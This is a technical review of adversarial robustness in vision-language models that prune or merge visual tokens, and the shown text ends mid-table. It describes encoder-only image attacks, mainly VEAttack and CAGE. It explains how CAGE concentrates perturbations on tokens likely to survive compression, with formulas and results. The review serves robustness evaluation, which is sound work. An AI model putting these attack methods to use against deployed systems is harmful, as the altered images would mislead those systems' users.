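# Security evaluation and defences for vision-language models that compress their visual tokens

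## How vision-language models work with fewer visual tokens

Large vision-language models (LVLMs) are AI systems that answer questions about images in ordinary language. An LVLM turns an image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens, each representing a small patch of the image. A single image can produce hundreds or thousands of tokens, which take up much of the model's running time and memory. Researchers have therefore designed compressors, which drop or merge most of the visual tokens while the model runs, and have judged them mainly on speed and on accuracy with ordinary images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argue that compression also changes how well a model withstands images altered to mislead it.

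### From image to answer

Much of the compression research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides each into a 24 by 24 grid of square patches, 576 in total. A vision encoder then converts each patch into a vector. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It uses attention to share information between patches. For each patch, it computes a weight for every other patch and mixes in their vectors in proportion to those weights. The encoder also carries one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Several compressors use the weights already computed between the class token and the patches to estimate which patches matter.

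A small network, the projector, converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. In LLaVA-1.5, each resulting visual token is a list of 4,096 numbers (Alvar, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *DivPrune*). The language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the 576 visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence, and produces the answer one token at a time.

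Visual tokens make up most of that sequence. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* that the text accompanying an image in LLaVA-1.5 is typically fewer than 100 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor that splits larger images into several pieces, uses up to 2,880 visual tokens, and Video-LLaVA uses 2,048 for eight frames of video.

Length is expensive because the language model also works by attention, which compares tokens in pairs. A sequence of 576 tokens gives 576 × 576 pairs, about 332,000. Twice as many tokens give four times as many pairs. (Tokens in a language model attend only to earlier ones, which roughly halves both counts and leaves the growth as it is.) For the whole computation, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VisionZip*, use the estimate

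T × (4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm)

where T is the number of layers, n the length of the sequence, d the size of each vector and m the inner width of the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that handles tokens one by one. Only the middle term grows with the square of n, and for a single image it is small. With d at 4,096 and m at about 11,000, the usual dimensions of a model with 7 billion parameters, it makes up some 3% of the total at 576 tokens and 13% at 2,880. It would overtake the other two terms at around 19,000 tokens, a length that long videos approach. So when a compressor shortens a LLaVA-1.5 sequence, most of the saving comes from the plain fact that every layer has fewer tokens to process.

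The language model stores intermediate results for each token so that it does not have to recompute them for every new word of the answer. The memory this takes shrinks in proportion to the number of visual tokens. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured it at 1,440 megabytes with 2,880 visual tokens and 80 megabytes with 160.

### The three choices in a compressor

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues define a compressor by where it acts, how it scores the visual tokens and how many it keeps. Their definition covers compressors inside the language model, but the same three choices also describe those that act before the language model.

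A compressor that acts before the language model shortens the sequence for every layer and can work without access to the model's internals. One that acts inside the model has to let all the tokens through the first layers, because it uses the computations there to decide which tokens to drop. FastV, the earliest method discussed here, drops tokens after the second layer. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues point out that a method like FastV also needs the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations of attention such as FlashAttention never write out.

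Many compressors score visual tokens by attention. Those that run before the language model use the weight each patch receives from the class token, or the average weight it receives from the other patches if the encoder has no class token. Those that run inside the language model usually use the weight each visual token receives from the words of the question, so they can keep different tokens from the same photograph for different questions. Other methods compare the visual tokens with one another and avoid keeping near-duplicates. DivPrune uses only this comparison, and looks for the subset of the required size in which the two most similar tokens are as far apart as possible, with distance defined as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. In practice, it picks a first token that is far from its nearest neighbour, then repeatedly adds the token farthest from all those already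 chosen.

Researchers disagree about whether compression should depend on the user's question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues consider text-guided compression more effective because a question usually concerns only part of the image. Two other groups, whose compressors ignore the question, found otherwise. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues observed that the early layers of the language model in LLaVA-1.5 direct attention to visual tokens late in the sequence, closest to the text. As a result, FastV tends to keep the bottom of the image regardless of its content. Yang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the encoder has already moved much of the information into a few tokens that may not lie on the object in question. In one of their examples, the tokens most related to a man are on the road. They also note that tokens chosen for a first question may suit a second one poorly when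 the model keeps them in memory for the whole conversation.

Depth in the language model may explain part of the disagreement. *When Text Matters* (2026) reports that, in three models, guidance from the question works best at a suitable depth. Its method prunes tokens early by encoder attention, then uses the question to choose among the remaining tokens halfway through the model.

The last choice is the token budget, K, which is the number of visual tokens left after compression. The retention rate is K divided by the original number of tokens, so keeping 64 of 576 tokens gives a rate of about 11%. Some compressors remove tokens in a single step, while others follow a schedule and remove them over several layers.

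### Selection and merging

Most attention-based compressors apply the budget through top-K selection, which keeps the K tokens with the highest importance scores. Suppose an image has eight tokens with these scores.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

With K = 4, the language model receives tokens 2, 4, 6 and 7 in their original order. Token 8 misses the cutoff by 0.02 and is discarded entirely, just like token 5, which scored much lower. If a slight change in the image raised token 8's score to 0.14 and lowered token 7's to 0.12, token 8 would replace token 7, and the language model would receive a different patch of the image.

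Merging reduces the loss of information by combining tokens instead of deleting them. VisionZip fills most of its budget by top-K selection. It then picks a few of the leftover tokens at even intervals, assigns each remaining token to the picked token it most resembles, and averages each group into a single token. In the example, a budget of five could hold the four surviving tokens and the average of tokens 1, 3, 5 and 8. That average keeps some information from all four patches but blurs them together, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues consider a source of noise.

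The table below describes the eight compressors that matter most for robustness research. The entries for FlowCut and PruMerge follow the descriptions by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who attacked models that use them. PyramidDrop is also called ViCo, the name Xing, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Conical Visual Concentration for Efficient Large Vision-Language Models*.

| Compressor | Where it acts | What it does |
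|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | Before the language model | Keeps the tokens that receive most attention in the vision encoder. Averages groups of similar leftovers into a few extra tokens. |
| VisPruner | Before the language model | Keeps one group of tokens by encoder attention. Removes near-duplicates from the rest until the budget is met, so that the background stays represented. |
| DivPrune | Before the language model | Ignores attention and keeps a subset of tokens that differ from one another as much as possible. |
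| FlowCut | Before the language model | Estimates from attention across several layers how much information passes through each token, and drops those that contribute least. |
| PruMerge | Before the language model | Selects representative tokens by attention, then merges each remaining token into a representative that resembles it. |
| FastV | Inside, after layer 2 | Ranks visual tokens by the average attention they receive and drops the lowest-ranked share for all later layers. |
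| PyramidDrop | Inside, in stages | Drops a further share of tokens at each stage, so that deeper layers handle fewer. A light similarity calculation decides which. |
| SparseVLM | Inside, over several layers | Sets aside distracting words in the question, ranks visual tokens by attention from the rest, and thins them out progressively. |

### What compression saves

The designers report large savings but measure them in different ways. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that FastV cuts arithmetic operations by 45% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 when it drops half the visual tokens after layer 2. The average score on four benchmarks stayed at 73.6. For their timing test, Chen, Zhao and colleagues instead dropped half the tokens at random before the language model. Time per question fell from 0.539 to 0.341 seconds, about the speed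 of the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on the benchmark used for timing fell from 82.0% to 80.5%.

Yang and colleagues timed LLaVA-NeXT 7B with its visual tokens reduced from 2,880 to 160. VisionZip cut the time to the first word of the answer from 218 to 27.8 milliseconds, a factor of 7.8, and the whole benchmark ran three times faster. FastV and SparseVLM, which pass the full sequence to the language model, took 119 and 128 milliseconds in the same test. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues claim that VisPruner cuts operations by 91% and delay by 75% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Xing and colleagues report 55% fewer operations on LLaVA-NeXT. Alvar and colleagues found that DivPrune reduces both delay and memory use.

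Accuracy depends on how many visual tokens the model keeps. In a comparison over ten benchmarks by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 of its 576 tokens retained 99.6% of its original performance under VisPruner, 98.4% under VisionZip, 94.4% under SparseVLM and 85.4% under FastV. With 32 tokens, the figures were 91.5%, 89.0%, 77.9% and 64.1%. The exact ranking deserves some caution because the same group developed VisPruner, but the widening gap is plausible, since keeping only 32 tokens leaves little room for a bad choice. When FastV drops only half the tokens, the scoring rule hardly matters. Chen and colleagues replaced its attention ranking with random choice and lost between 0.2 and 1.7 points on each of four benchmarks.

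Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that dynamic systems often adjust the retention rate automatically to the current load or the available computing power. They cite earlier work for this and did not survey such systems themselves. In such a system, the same image could reach the language model as 576 tokens when load is light and as 64 when it is heavy.

### Attacked images

An adversarial image is an ordinary image plus a small change computed to make the model answer wrongly. The attacker may alter every pixel, but evaluators cap the change to each colour value at a perturbation bound, ε. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 2/255 lets each one move by at most two steps, which a viewer would hardly notice.

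LVLMs that use all their visual tokens generally tolerate small random noise, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues observe, so an attacker has to search for a small change that does damage. Gradient-based search starts with a measure of damage, such as how improbable the model finds the correct answer. Because neural networks consist mostly of smooth operations, the attacker can use calculus to compute the gradient, which describes how this measure responds to a tiny change in each pixel value. One such method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the pixels a little in the direction that increases the damage and pulls back any value that has gone past the bound. Top-K selection obstructs this method because small changes in the scores leave the set of selected tokens the same until it changes abruptly, and the gradient carries almost no information about that jump.

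An attacker's options depend on their access to the system. An attacker with full access knows the whole system, including the compressor and its budget, and can in principle work backwards from the final answer to the pixels, though this takes a lot of computation. An attacker with encoder-only access knows the vision encoder but not the compressor, the token budget or the language model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because many LVLMs use a published encoder even when the rest of the system is proprietary. An attacker with neither can still prepare the image on another model, called a surrogate, and hope that the effect transfers to the target.

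VEAttack, which Mei and colleagues published in 2025, needs encoder-only access, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues use it as the baseline for their own attack. As they describe it, VEAttack compares the encoder's output for the clean image, H, with its output for the altered image, H′, and searches for the change that maximises

1 − S(H, H′)

where S is cosine similarity. No question or correct answer enters the calculation, so a single altered image can disturb the replies to many different questions. The comparison covers all the visual tokens, including those that a compressor would go on to discard.

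Evaluators report clean accuracy, the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly on unmodified images, and robust accuracy, the percentage it answers correctly on attacked images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested an uncompressed LLaVA model on 1,000 questions from VQA-v2, a general benchmark of questions about photographs. Clean accuracy was 74.5%, and robust accuracy under VEAttack with a bound of 2/255 was 55.8%. The robust figure holds only for that attack at that bound, and a better attack on the same model would produce a lower one. A high robust accuracy may therefore mean that the model resists attacks well or that the attack was poorly suited to it.

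## The case that full-token tests overstate robustness

Evaluators will probably test a compressed model with an attack designed for uncompressed ones, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that this overstates the model's robustness. Such an attack looks for a change that disturbs all the visual tokens, but the compressed model answers from the few that survive compression. The researchers call this the optimisation-inference mismatch. To measure how much damage the older attacks miss, they built CAGE (from "Compression-AliGnEd attack"), which concentrates on the tokens most likely to survive.

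Zhang, Liu and colleagues worded their claim more cautiously in the later version of their paper. In the January 2026 preprint, they wrote that attacks on the encoder "can substantially overestimate the robustness of compressed LVLMs". In the abstract for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, they wrote that these attacks "cannot fully disclose the robustness vulnerabilities". The results seem not to have changed. The website Paper Notes' summary of the conference version gives the same figures as the preprint for the pilot experiment at 16 tokens, the averages at 192 tokens and the uncompressed model.

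### Effort spent on discarded tokens

The baseline in these experiments is VEAttack. Mei and colleagues explain in *VEAttack* that attacking the whole model requires gradients from every part of it and correct answers for each task, so the work required grows with the number of tasks. An attack on the encoder avoids both requirements. Encoder attacks are therefore a natural choice for routine robustness tests, and a weakness in them would affect many results.

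VEAttack compares all the tokens, so part of its search goes into disturbing tokens that the language model never receives. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this budget dilution. They also suggest that an attack on the full set may get some of its effect from interactions between tokens, and that this effect can disappear when the compressor removes the background. They call this dependency disruption.

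Neither loss is necessarily large. The encoder mixes information between patches, so altered pixels in a discarded patch can still affect a retained token. VisionZip and PruMerge also average discarded tokens into the ones they pass on. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much effectiveness an ordinary attack loses.

### The pilot experiments

Zhang, Liu and colleagues first ran VEAttack on 100 images with a LLaVA model that used VisionZip. They measured each token's distortion as one minus the cosine similarity between its clean and attacked vectors. They then ranked the tokens by the attention they received in the attacked image and averaged the distortion over the top K. The average was highest for the smallest K and fell steadily as K increased. A compressor that keeps high-attention tokens therefore keeps the most distorted ones rather than pruning them.

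This result also slightly weakens the budget-dilution argument. If an ordinary attack already distorts the tokens likely to survive compression more than the others, it wastes less effort on discarded tokens than an even spread over all 576 would. Because the ranking is computed from the attacked image, the experiment cannot establish whether VEAttack distorts tokens that were already important or whether distortion makes tokens receive more attention.

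The second pilot tested the mismatch more directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed VEAttack to count distortion only on the tokens with the highest attention, and varied the number of tokens counted (the attack budget). They tried each version on models with three different token budgets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Tokens the attack counts | Model with 16 tokens | Model with 64 tokens | Model with 192 tokens |
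|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 49.7 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Top 192 | 45.3 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Top 64 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| Top 16 | 44.4 | 56.0 | 60.4 |

When the model keeps 16 tokens, its robust accuracy is 49.7% under the full-token attack and 44.4% under an attack with the same 16-token budget. Each model's robust accuracy is lowest when the attack's token budget matches its own, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that matching the budgets makes an attack stronger.

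The table supports a looser version of that conclusion better than a strict one. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from cutting the attack budget to 192 tokens, whatever the model's budget is. For the 16-token model, this first cut lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, and cutting further to 16 lowers it by only another 0.9. For the 64-token model, going from 192 to an exact match lowers accuracy by another 0.1 points. However, attacking too few tokens makes the test less reliable. Against the 192-token model, an attack on the top 16 tokens leaves accuracy at 60.4%, which makes the model look safer than the ordinary attack does.

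The pilot also leaves out the uncompressed model, so a reader cannot tell whether the attack on the top 192 tokens works especially well on compressed models or is stronger in general.

### Survival probability

An attacker with encoder-only access cannot match the model's budget because they do not know it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues handle this by treating the budget K as a random number. They rank the tokens by importance score, counting from 0, and note that top-K selection keeps a token exactly when K is greater than its rank r. The survival probability of the token is then

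π(r) = P(K > r)

In the main experiments, K is equally likely to be any whole number from 16 to 192, which gives 177 possible budgets. The token of rank 100 survives if K is at least 101, which is true for 92 of those budgets, so its survival probability is 92/177, or about 0.52. Tokens of rank 0 to 15 always survive, and those with a rank number of 192 or more never do.

CAGE distorts tokens in proportion to their survival probability and tries to raise the importance scores of the tokens it has distorted most, so that the compressor will keep them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues considered using attention weights directly to distribute the distortion, but rejected this because attention falls mostly on a few tokens. That would leave almost no effort for the middle-ranked tokens that a moderate token budget still keeps. Raising the importance scores compensates for top-K selection changing in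 jumps, which gives gradient-based search little to follow.

In an experiment on VQA-v2 with VisionZip, adding the second aim lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points with all 576 tokens (from 50.8% to 49.4%) and by 3.0 points with 16 tokens (from 45.7% to 42.7%). The larger drop with 16 tokens fits the explanation, since a token's rank matters more when few tokens are kept.

The method depends on a good guess about how compressors rank tokens. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues ranked tokens by the size of a vector inside the encoder instead of by attention, robust accuracy at 64 tokens was 60.6%, compared with 43.0% for the attention version and 53.5% for VEAttack. Using the wrong score therefore made the attack weaker than VEAttack, which does not take compression into account.

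### Results on LLaVA

The main experiment covered five compressors that reduce the visual tokens before they reach the language model: VisionZip, VisPruner, DivPrune, FlowCut and PruMerge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 image-question pairs from each of three benchmarks: VQA-v2, TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image, and GQA, which asks about relations between objects. Both attacks had access only to the encoder and a perturbation bound of 2/255. An answer counted as correct if it contained any reference answer as a whole word.

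The table shows, in order, clean accuracy, robust accuracy under VEAttack and robust accuracy under CAGE. The rows from 192 to 16 are averages over the five compressors. In the last row, the model received no visual tokens and answered from the question alone.

| Visual tokens | GQA | TextVQA | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 60.3 / 42.3 / 39.4 | 57.5 / 34.7 / 26.5 | 74.5 / 55.8 / 49.4 |
| 192 | 56.1 / 40.8 / 36.2 | 56.7 / 33.5 / 23.4 | 73.4 / 55.4 / 47.2 |
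| 64 | 52.6 / 40.2 / 34.9 | 53.4 / 31.1 / 18.9 | 69.8 / 54.0 / 45.0 |
| 16 | 46.2 / 38.7 / 33.1 | 40.1 / 25.5 / 15.7 | 61.6 / 50.3 / 42.9 |
| 0 | 21.7 | 10.3 | 44.3 |

Robust accuracy was 3.1 to 13.8 points lower under CAGE than under VEAttack in all 75 combinations of compressor, benchmark and reduced budget. The gap was widest on TextVQA. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that answers often depend on a few patches containing letters, and are hard to recover from the rest of the image when those patches are damaged.

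### A ratio that misleads

Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, falls as the token budget shrinks, but so does clean accuracy, because the model has less of the image to work with. To separate the two effects, Zhang, Liu and colleagues use conditional robust accuracy, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

Under VEAttack, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy mostly rises as compression gets stronger. It goes from 0.75 with all tokens to 0.82 with 16 on VQA-v2, and from 0.70 to 0.84 on GQA. An evaluator with only these numbers could reasonably conclude that compression protects the model. Under CAGE, however, the VQA-v2 ratio dips from 0.66 with all tokens to 0.64 with 192, then rises to 0.70 with 16. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the dip to CAGE damaging the same tokens that keep clean accuracy high at moderate budgets. The ratio later rises because clean accuracy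 falls quickly once only a handful of tokens remain, while robust accuracy has little further to fall.

Accuracy on VQA-v2 has little further to fall, mainly because the model answers 44.3% of the questions correctly without seeing the image (last row of the table). No attack on the image can be expected to push accuracy far below this blind floor. CAGE lowers it slightly further, to 42.9% at 16 tokens, so an attacked image can be a little worse than no image.

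Correct guesses made without the image also distort the ratio, because they count in both the numerator and the denominator. Subtracting the blind accuracy from both, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not do, corrects for this and gives the share of the image's contribution that survives the attack. For VEAttack on VQA-v2, that share is 38% with all tokens, 38% with 64 and 35% with 16, so the apparent benefit of compression on that benchmark came from the guesses.

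On GQA, robustness to VEAttack still appears to grow after the correction, as the share that survives rises from 53% with all tokens to 69% with 16. Under CAGE, a newer and better attack, the share stays between 42% and 47% at the budgets in the table. GQA therefore supports the argument better than the benchmarks with larger headline gaps, because the apparent growth disappears under the better attack.

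### How much of the gap depends on compression

CAGE also beats VEAttack without compression, which complicates the argument. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think this is because CAGE concentrates on the tokens that matter most for the answer. Their TextVQA results for VisionZip at 64 tokens show how far this advantage can be separated from the effect of compression.

| Robust accuracy on TextVQA | VEAttack | CAGE |
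|---|---|---|
| All 576 tokens | 34.7% | 26.5% |
| VisionZip, 64 tokens | 32.0% | 18.3% |

An evaluator who ran the older attack, VEAttack, on the uncompressed model would report 34.7% accuracy, while the compressed model scores 18.3% under CAGE. Switching to CAGE without turning on the compressor would remove 8.2 points, half of this 16.4-point error. Turning on the compressor but keeping VEAttack would remove 2.7 points, the same amount by which compression lowers clean accuracy. The other 5.5 points appear only when the evaluator changes both the attack and the model, and they are the part expected from the mismatch.

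The averages over the five compressors are smaller. On TextVQA, the gap between the attacks grows from 8.2 points with all tokens to at most 12.2, at a budget of 64. On VQA-v2 it grows from 6.4 to at most 9.0, and on GQA from 2.9 to at most 5.6. Across all reduced budgets, the gap grows by 1.0 to 4.0 points. A single difference of that size on 1,000 questions would be weak evidence, but the gap grows on every benchmark at every reduced budget. Accuracies near the blind floor probably limit how much it can grow.

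DivPrune ignores attention when it chooses tokens, so if the extra damage comes from aligning the attack with attention-based selection, it should be smaller for DivPrune. On TextVQA and VQA-v2 it is close to zero, as the gap between the two attacks stays within 1.6 points of the gap on the uncompressed model at every budget. GQA fits this explanation less well, because the gap under DivPrune grows from 2.9 points to 7.1 at 16 tokens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that a varied selection of tokens will often include some from the regions that receive most attention, so CAGE can still affect the answer through them.

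The best evidence for the mismatch comes from a side experiment on VQA-v2 with VisionZip, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed the range of budgets that CAGE assumes. The table again gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Visual tokens | VEAttack | CAGE, range 16–64 | CAGE, range 16–192 | CAGE, range 16–384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 55.8 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| 192 | 55.7 | 52.4 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
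| 64 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| 32 | 51.3 | 42.0 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| 16 | 49.7 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

With the narrow range, CAGE outperforms VEAttack by only 1.6 points on the uncompressed model but by 9.3 points on the model with 32 tokens, a difference that the attack's general strength cannot explain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose the default range of 16 to 192 because it does more damage overall, but much of that damage also occurs without compression. An evaluator who wants to know what compression adds would learn more from the narrow range.

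### Larger changes to the image

The results so far used a perturbation bound of 2/255. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the VQA-v2 test with VisionZip at higher bounds, and CAGE's advantage over VEAttack shrank. At 4/255, it was 1.6 points on the uncompressed model and 4.9 at 64 tokens. At 8/255, accuracy at 192 tokens was 42.5% under VEAttack and 42.6% under CAGE, and the two attacks were about one point apart at 128, 64 and 32 tokens. A clear gap remained only at 16 tokens, where accuracy was 43.2% under VEAttack and 38.9% under CAGE.

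Their explanation is that an attack allowed to alter the pixels more can succeed even if some of its distortion is wasted on tokens that compression removes. VEAttack at 8/255 heavily distorts every token, including those that survive compression. The blind floor also affects the comparison, because at 8/255 every result for the compressed model is below 44.3% and there is hardly any accuracy left to lose. TextVQA would have been a better test of whether the gap really closes, because its blind accuracy is 10.3%.

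On this benchmark, an evaluator who allows changes of 8/255 gets nearly the same result from either attack, as long as the model keeps at least 32 tokens. The choice of attack matters most for the smallest changes, which are also the hardest for a person to notice.

### A model that already merges tokens

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model from Alibaba whose encoder merges neighbouring patches, so a 336 by 336 pixel image gives 144 visual tokens instead of 576. They reduced these to 72 and to 36 with three compressors, VisionZip, VisPruner and DivPrune. The table shows the average robust accuracy under VEAttack and under CAGE.

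| Visual tokens | GQA | TextVQA | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 35.5 / 35.2 | 38.0 / 33.9 | 40.3 / 40.2 |
| 72 | 35.2 / 34.7 | 31.0 / 28.0 | 36.9 / 32.3 |
| 36 | 34.4 / 33.2 | 22.5 / 18.2 | 32.6 / 31.4 |

The gaps on Qwen2.5-VL are much smaller than on LLaVA, at most 4.6 points. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think this is because an encoder attack on this model already works on merged tokens, which are closer to what the language model receives.

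That is plausible, but it does not explain the whole pattern. On VQA-v2, the two attacks are almost equal with all 144 tokens, so the 4.6-point gap at 72 tokens can hardly come from a generally stronger attack. If the mismatch caused the gap, it should persist or widen at 36 tokens, but it drops to 1.2 points. The drop is not due to accuracy reaching the level possible without the image, which is only 17.0% for Qwen2.5-VL on these questions. On TextVQA, the gap is 4.1 points without compression and 4.3 at 36 tokens, so compression explains almost none of it. These results support the claim that CAGE is at least as strong as VEAttack on a second model, but they do little to show whether the mismatch is a general problem.

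### Later tests by other researchers

In two papers from September 2026, researchers compare their own new attacks with existing ones, including CAGE. The two teams overlap, so the papers are not independent of each other, but neither team includes the designers of CAGE.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, ran CAGE and VEAttack on LLaVA-1.5 with all its tokens and counted how many correct answers became wrong. On POPE, which tests whether a model can identify the objects present in an image, VEAttack changed 38.7% of them and CAGE 39.5%. On MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning, the figures were 38.3% and 39.8%. CAGE was clearly stronger only on TextVQA, with 71.4% against 61.0%. The large advantage that Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured without compression may therefore hold only on certain benchmarks. When Li and colleagues compressed the tokens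 with VisionZip, CAGE caused errors that did not occur with all the tokens in just 3% to 10% of the questions they could fairly count.

The other test largely removes the blind floor. In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly with the original image and wrongly with a black one. At the same bound of 2/255, CAGE reduced accuracy with all tokens from 93.2% to 34.4%, averaged over four sets of questions. With 64 tokens, it reduced accuracy from 83.0% to 25.7%, averaged over four compressors. Compression therefore made the attack somewhat more damaging in proportion, lowering the ratio of robust to clean accuracy from 0.37 to 0.31. But most of the damage occurred without compression, since CAGE with all tokens made the model fail on 64.5% of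 the questions it had answered correctly on clean images.

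## The case that compression creates failures of its own

In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues go further than the designers of CAGE and claim that compression adds failures of its own. For some altered images, the model answers correctly when it uses all the tokens and wrongly only when the compressor is on. A robustness test of the uncompressed model would miss these failures, and an engineer could not reproduce them with compression off. If a system compresses more when it is busy, the same image could fail only at busy times.

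Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trace these failures to token ranking. A small change in the image reorders the importance scores, and the compressor then discards tokens that the answer depends on.

### Random noise

In their first experiment, which involved no attacker, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added random noise, bounded at 16/255 and 32/255, to images from POPE and lowered the token retention rate from 1.0 (no compression) to 0.1. The noise did little harm when the models used all their tokens, but much more once compression was on.

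In their later tests with noise at 32/255, LLaVA's accuracy on POPE with all tokens fell from 97.8% on clean images to 95.5% on noisy ones. When FastV kept a fifth of the tokens, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 79.1%, a loss about four times as large.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured these percentages only on questions that the model answers differently when the image is missing. POPE questions are yes-or-no, so the model would get any filtered question it answers correctly wrong without the image. A model that had lost everything in the image would score about 2% on these questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The filter removes the correct guesses that complicated the VQA-v2 results for CAGE, but it also makes the losses look larger than they would on the full benchmark.

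### Restoring the clean ranking

Noise could hurt a compressed model in two ways. It could damage the tokens' content, so that the few tokens kept no longer hold enough information. Or it could leave the content usable but change the scores, so that the model keeps the wrong tokens.

To separate these explanations, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compressed each noisy image twice. In one run, the compressor ranked the noisy image's tokens as usual. In the other, it kept the tokens that had ranked highest in the clean image, but their content still came from the noisy one. Using the clean ranking recovered most of the lost accuracy. When they repeated the test with noise at 64/255, accuracy with the clean ranking stayed close to the accuracy on clean images.

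An invented example shows why this points to the ranking. Suppose a user asks for a bus's route number, and the compressor keeps three of the image's six tokens.

| Patch | Score, clean image | Score, noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the bus | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Windscreen | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Route number | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Road | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Tree | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the clean image, the route number takes the last of the three places. The noise lowers its score by 0.02 and raises the sky's score by the same amount, so the language model receives a patch of sky instead and must answer without the route number's token. That token, though noisy, may still contain enough information to identify the number. If the model answers correctly when the clean ranking is restored and it receives the same noisy token, the error came from the ranking rather than the token's content.

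Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much random noise disturbs the ranking in Qwen2.5-VL. As the noise grew, the ranking diverged further from the clean one. Fewer of the 100 highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top 100, and more of the 100 lowest-ranked tokens moved into it.

The restored-ranking test is a diagnostic tool and could not serve as a defence, because it needs the clean image. It also covers only random noise. An attack such as CAGE deliberately distorts the tokens likely to survive compression, so even a correct ranking would pass on damaged tokens.

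### Why the mistake is permanent

Without compression, the same reordering does little harm. A language model recomputes its attention weights in every layer. If the route number receives a weight of 0.15 in one layer, it may receive 0.30 in the next, because its token is still in the sequence.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tracked the token ranking through the layers of a model under their own attack. At layer 2, tokens from the bottom 100 moved into the top 100, but later layers shifted attention back to the tokens that mattered. FastV removes tokens after layer 2, before this correction can happen, so the later layers can attend only to the tokens that remain. The words of the question may have picked up a little information from the discarded tokens in the first two layers, but evidently too little in many cases.

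A compressor that works in stages, such as PyramidDrop, has the same problem. Each stage selects from the tokens that the previous one kept, so later stages cannot recover a token dropped at the first.

### When a changed ranking matters

Selecting different patches does not necessarily change the answer. If a patch of sky had replaced one of several patches showing the side of the bus, the remaining patches would still have contained the information needed to answer.

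Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, found this kind of harmless replacement in FasterVLM, a compressor that ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the class token. After mild noise, only 13% of the 15 highest-ranked tokens were still in the top 15. The original 15 moved by an average of 288 places, about as far as if all 576 tokens had been shuffled at random. Yet accuracy hardly changed, which the researchers attribute to neighbouring patches with nearly the same content taking their place. They report a sharp drop in accuracy only with stronger noise or a smaller token budget.

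The tokens whose attention rankings change are also often the least important. In *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) added mild noise to images, rescaled them and changed the colour of the padding around them. The rankings changed markedly, but mostly in uninformative regions. In a sports scene, for example, the model kept attending to the players, the ball and the banners throughout.

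Song and colleagues also found that quite different selections of tokens can work about equally well. They compared selecting tokens by attention with selecting varied tokens relevant to the question. When each method kept 64 tokens, the two sets had only 18% to 26% of their combined tokens in common, yet accuracy differed by at most 3.1 points on any of four benchmarks. Methods with similar average accuracy can still differ on individual questions. When Song and colleagues compared attention-only and diversity-only versions of their own compressor on GQA, only one of the two was right on 13.4% of the questions.

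According to these findings, token rankings are often unstable, but this is usually harmless. It should cause an error mainly when no remaining token carries the same information as the discarded one, as with a small piece of text or a single distant object. Compression may also keep useless tokens even when nobody has altered the image. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (2025) reports that attention from the language model gives inflated scores to empty padding.

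Li and colleagues ran the most direct independent test of the mechanism. They used VEAttack on LLaVA with VisionZip and collected images at the point where the compressed model first failed while the uncompressed model still answered correctly. They then kept the attacked encoder output unchanged and replaced 7.5% of the tokens selected by attention with discarded ones, which is fewer than five tokens at a budget of 64.

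| Change to the selected tokens | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Random exchange | 17.4% |
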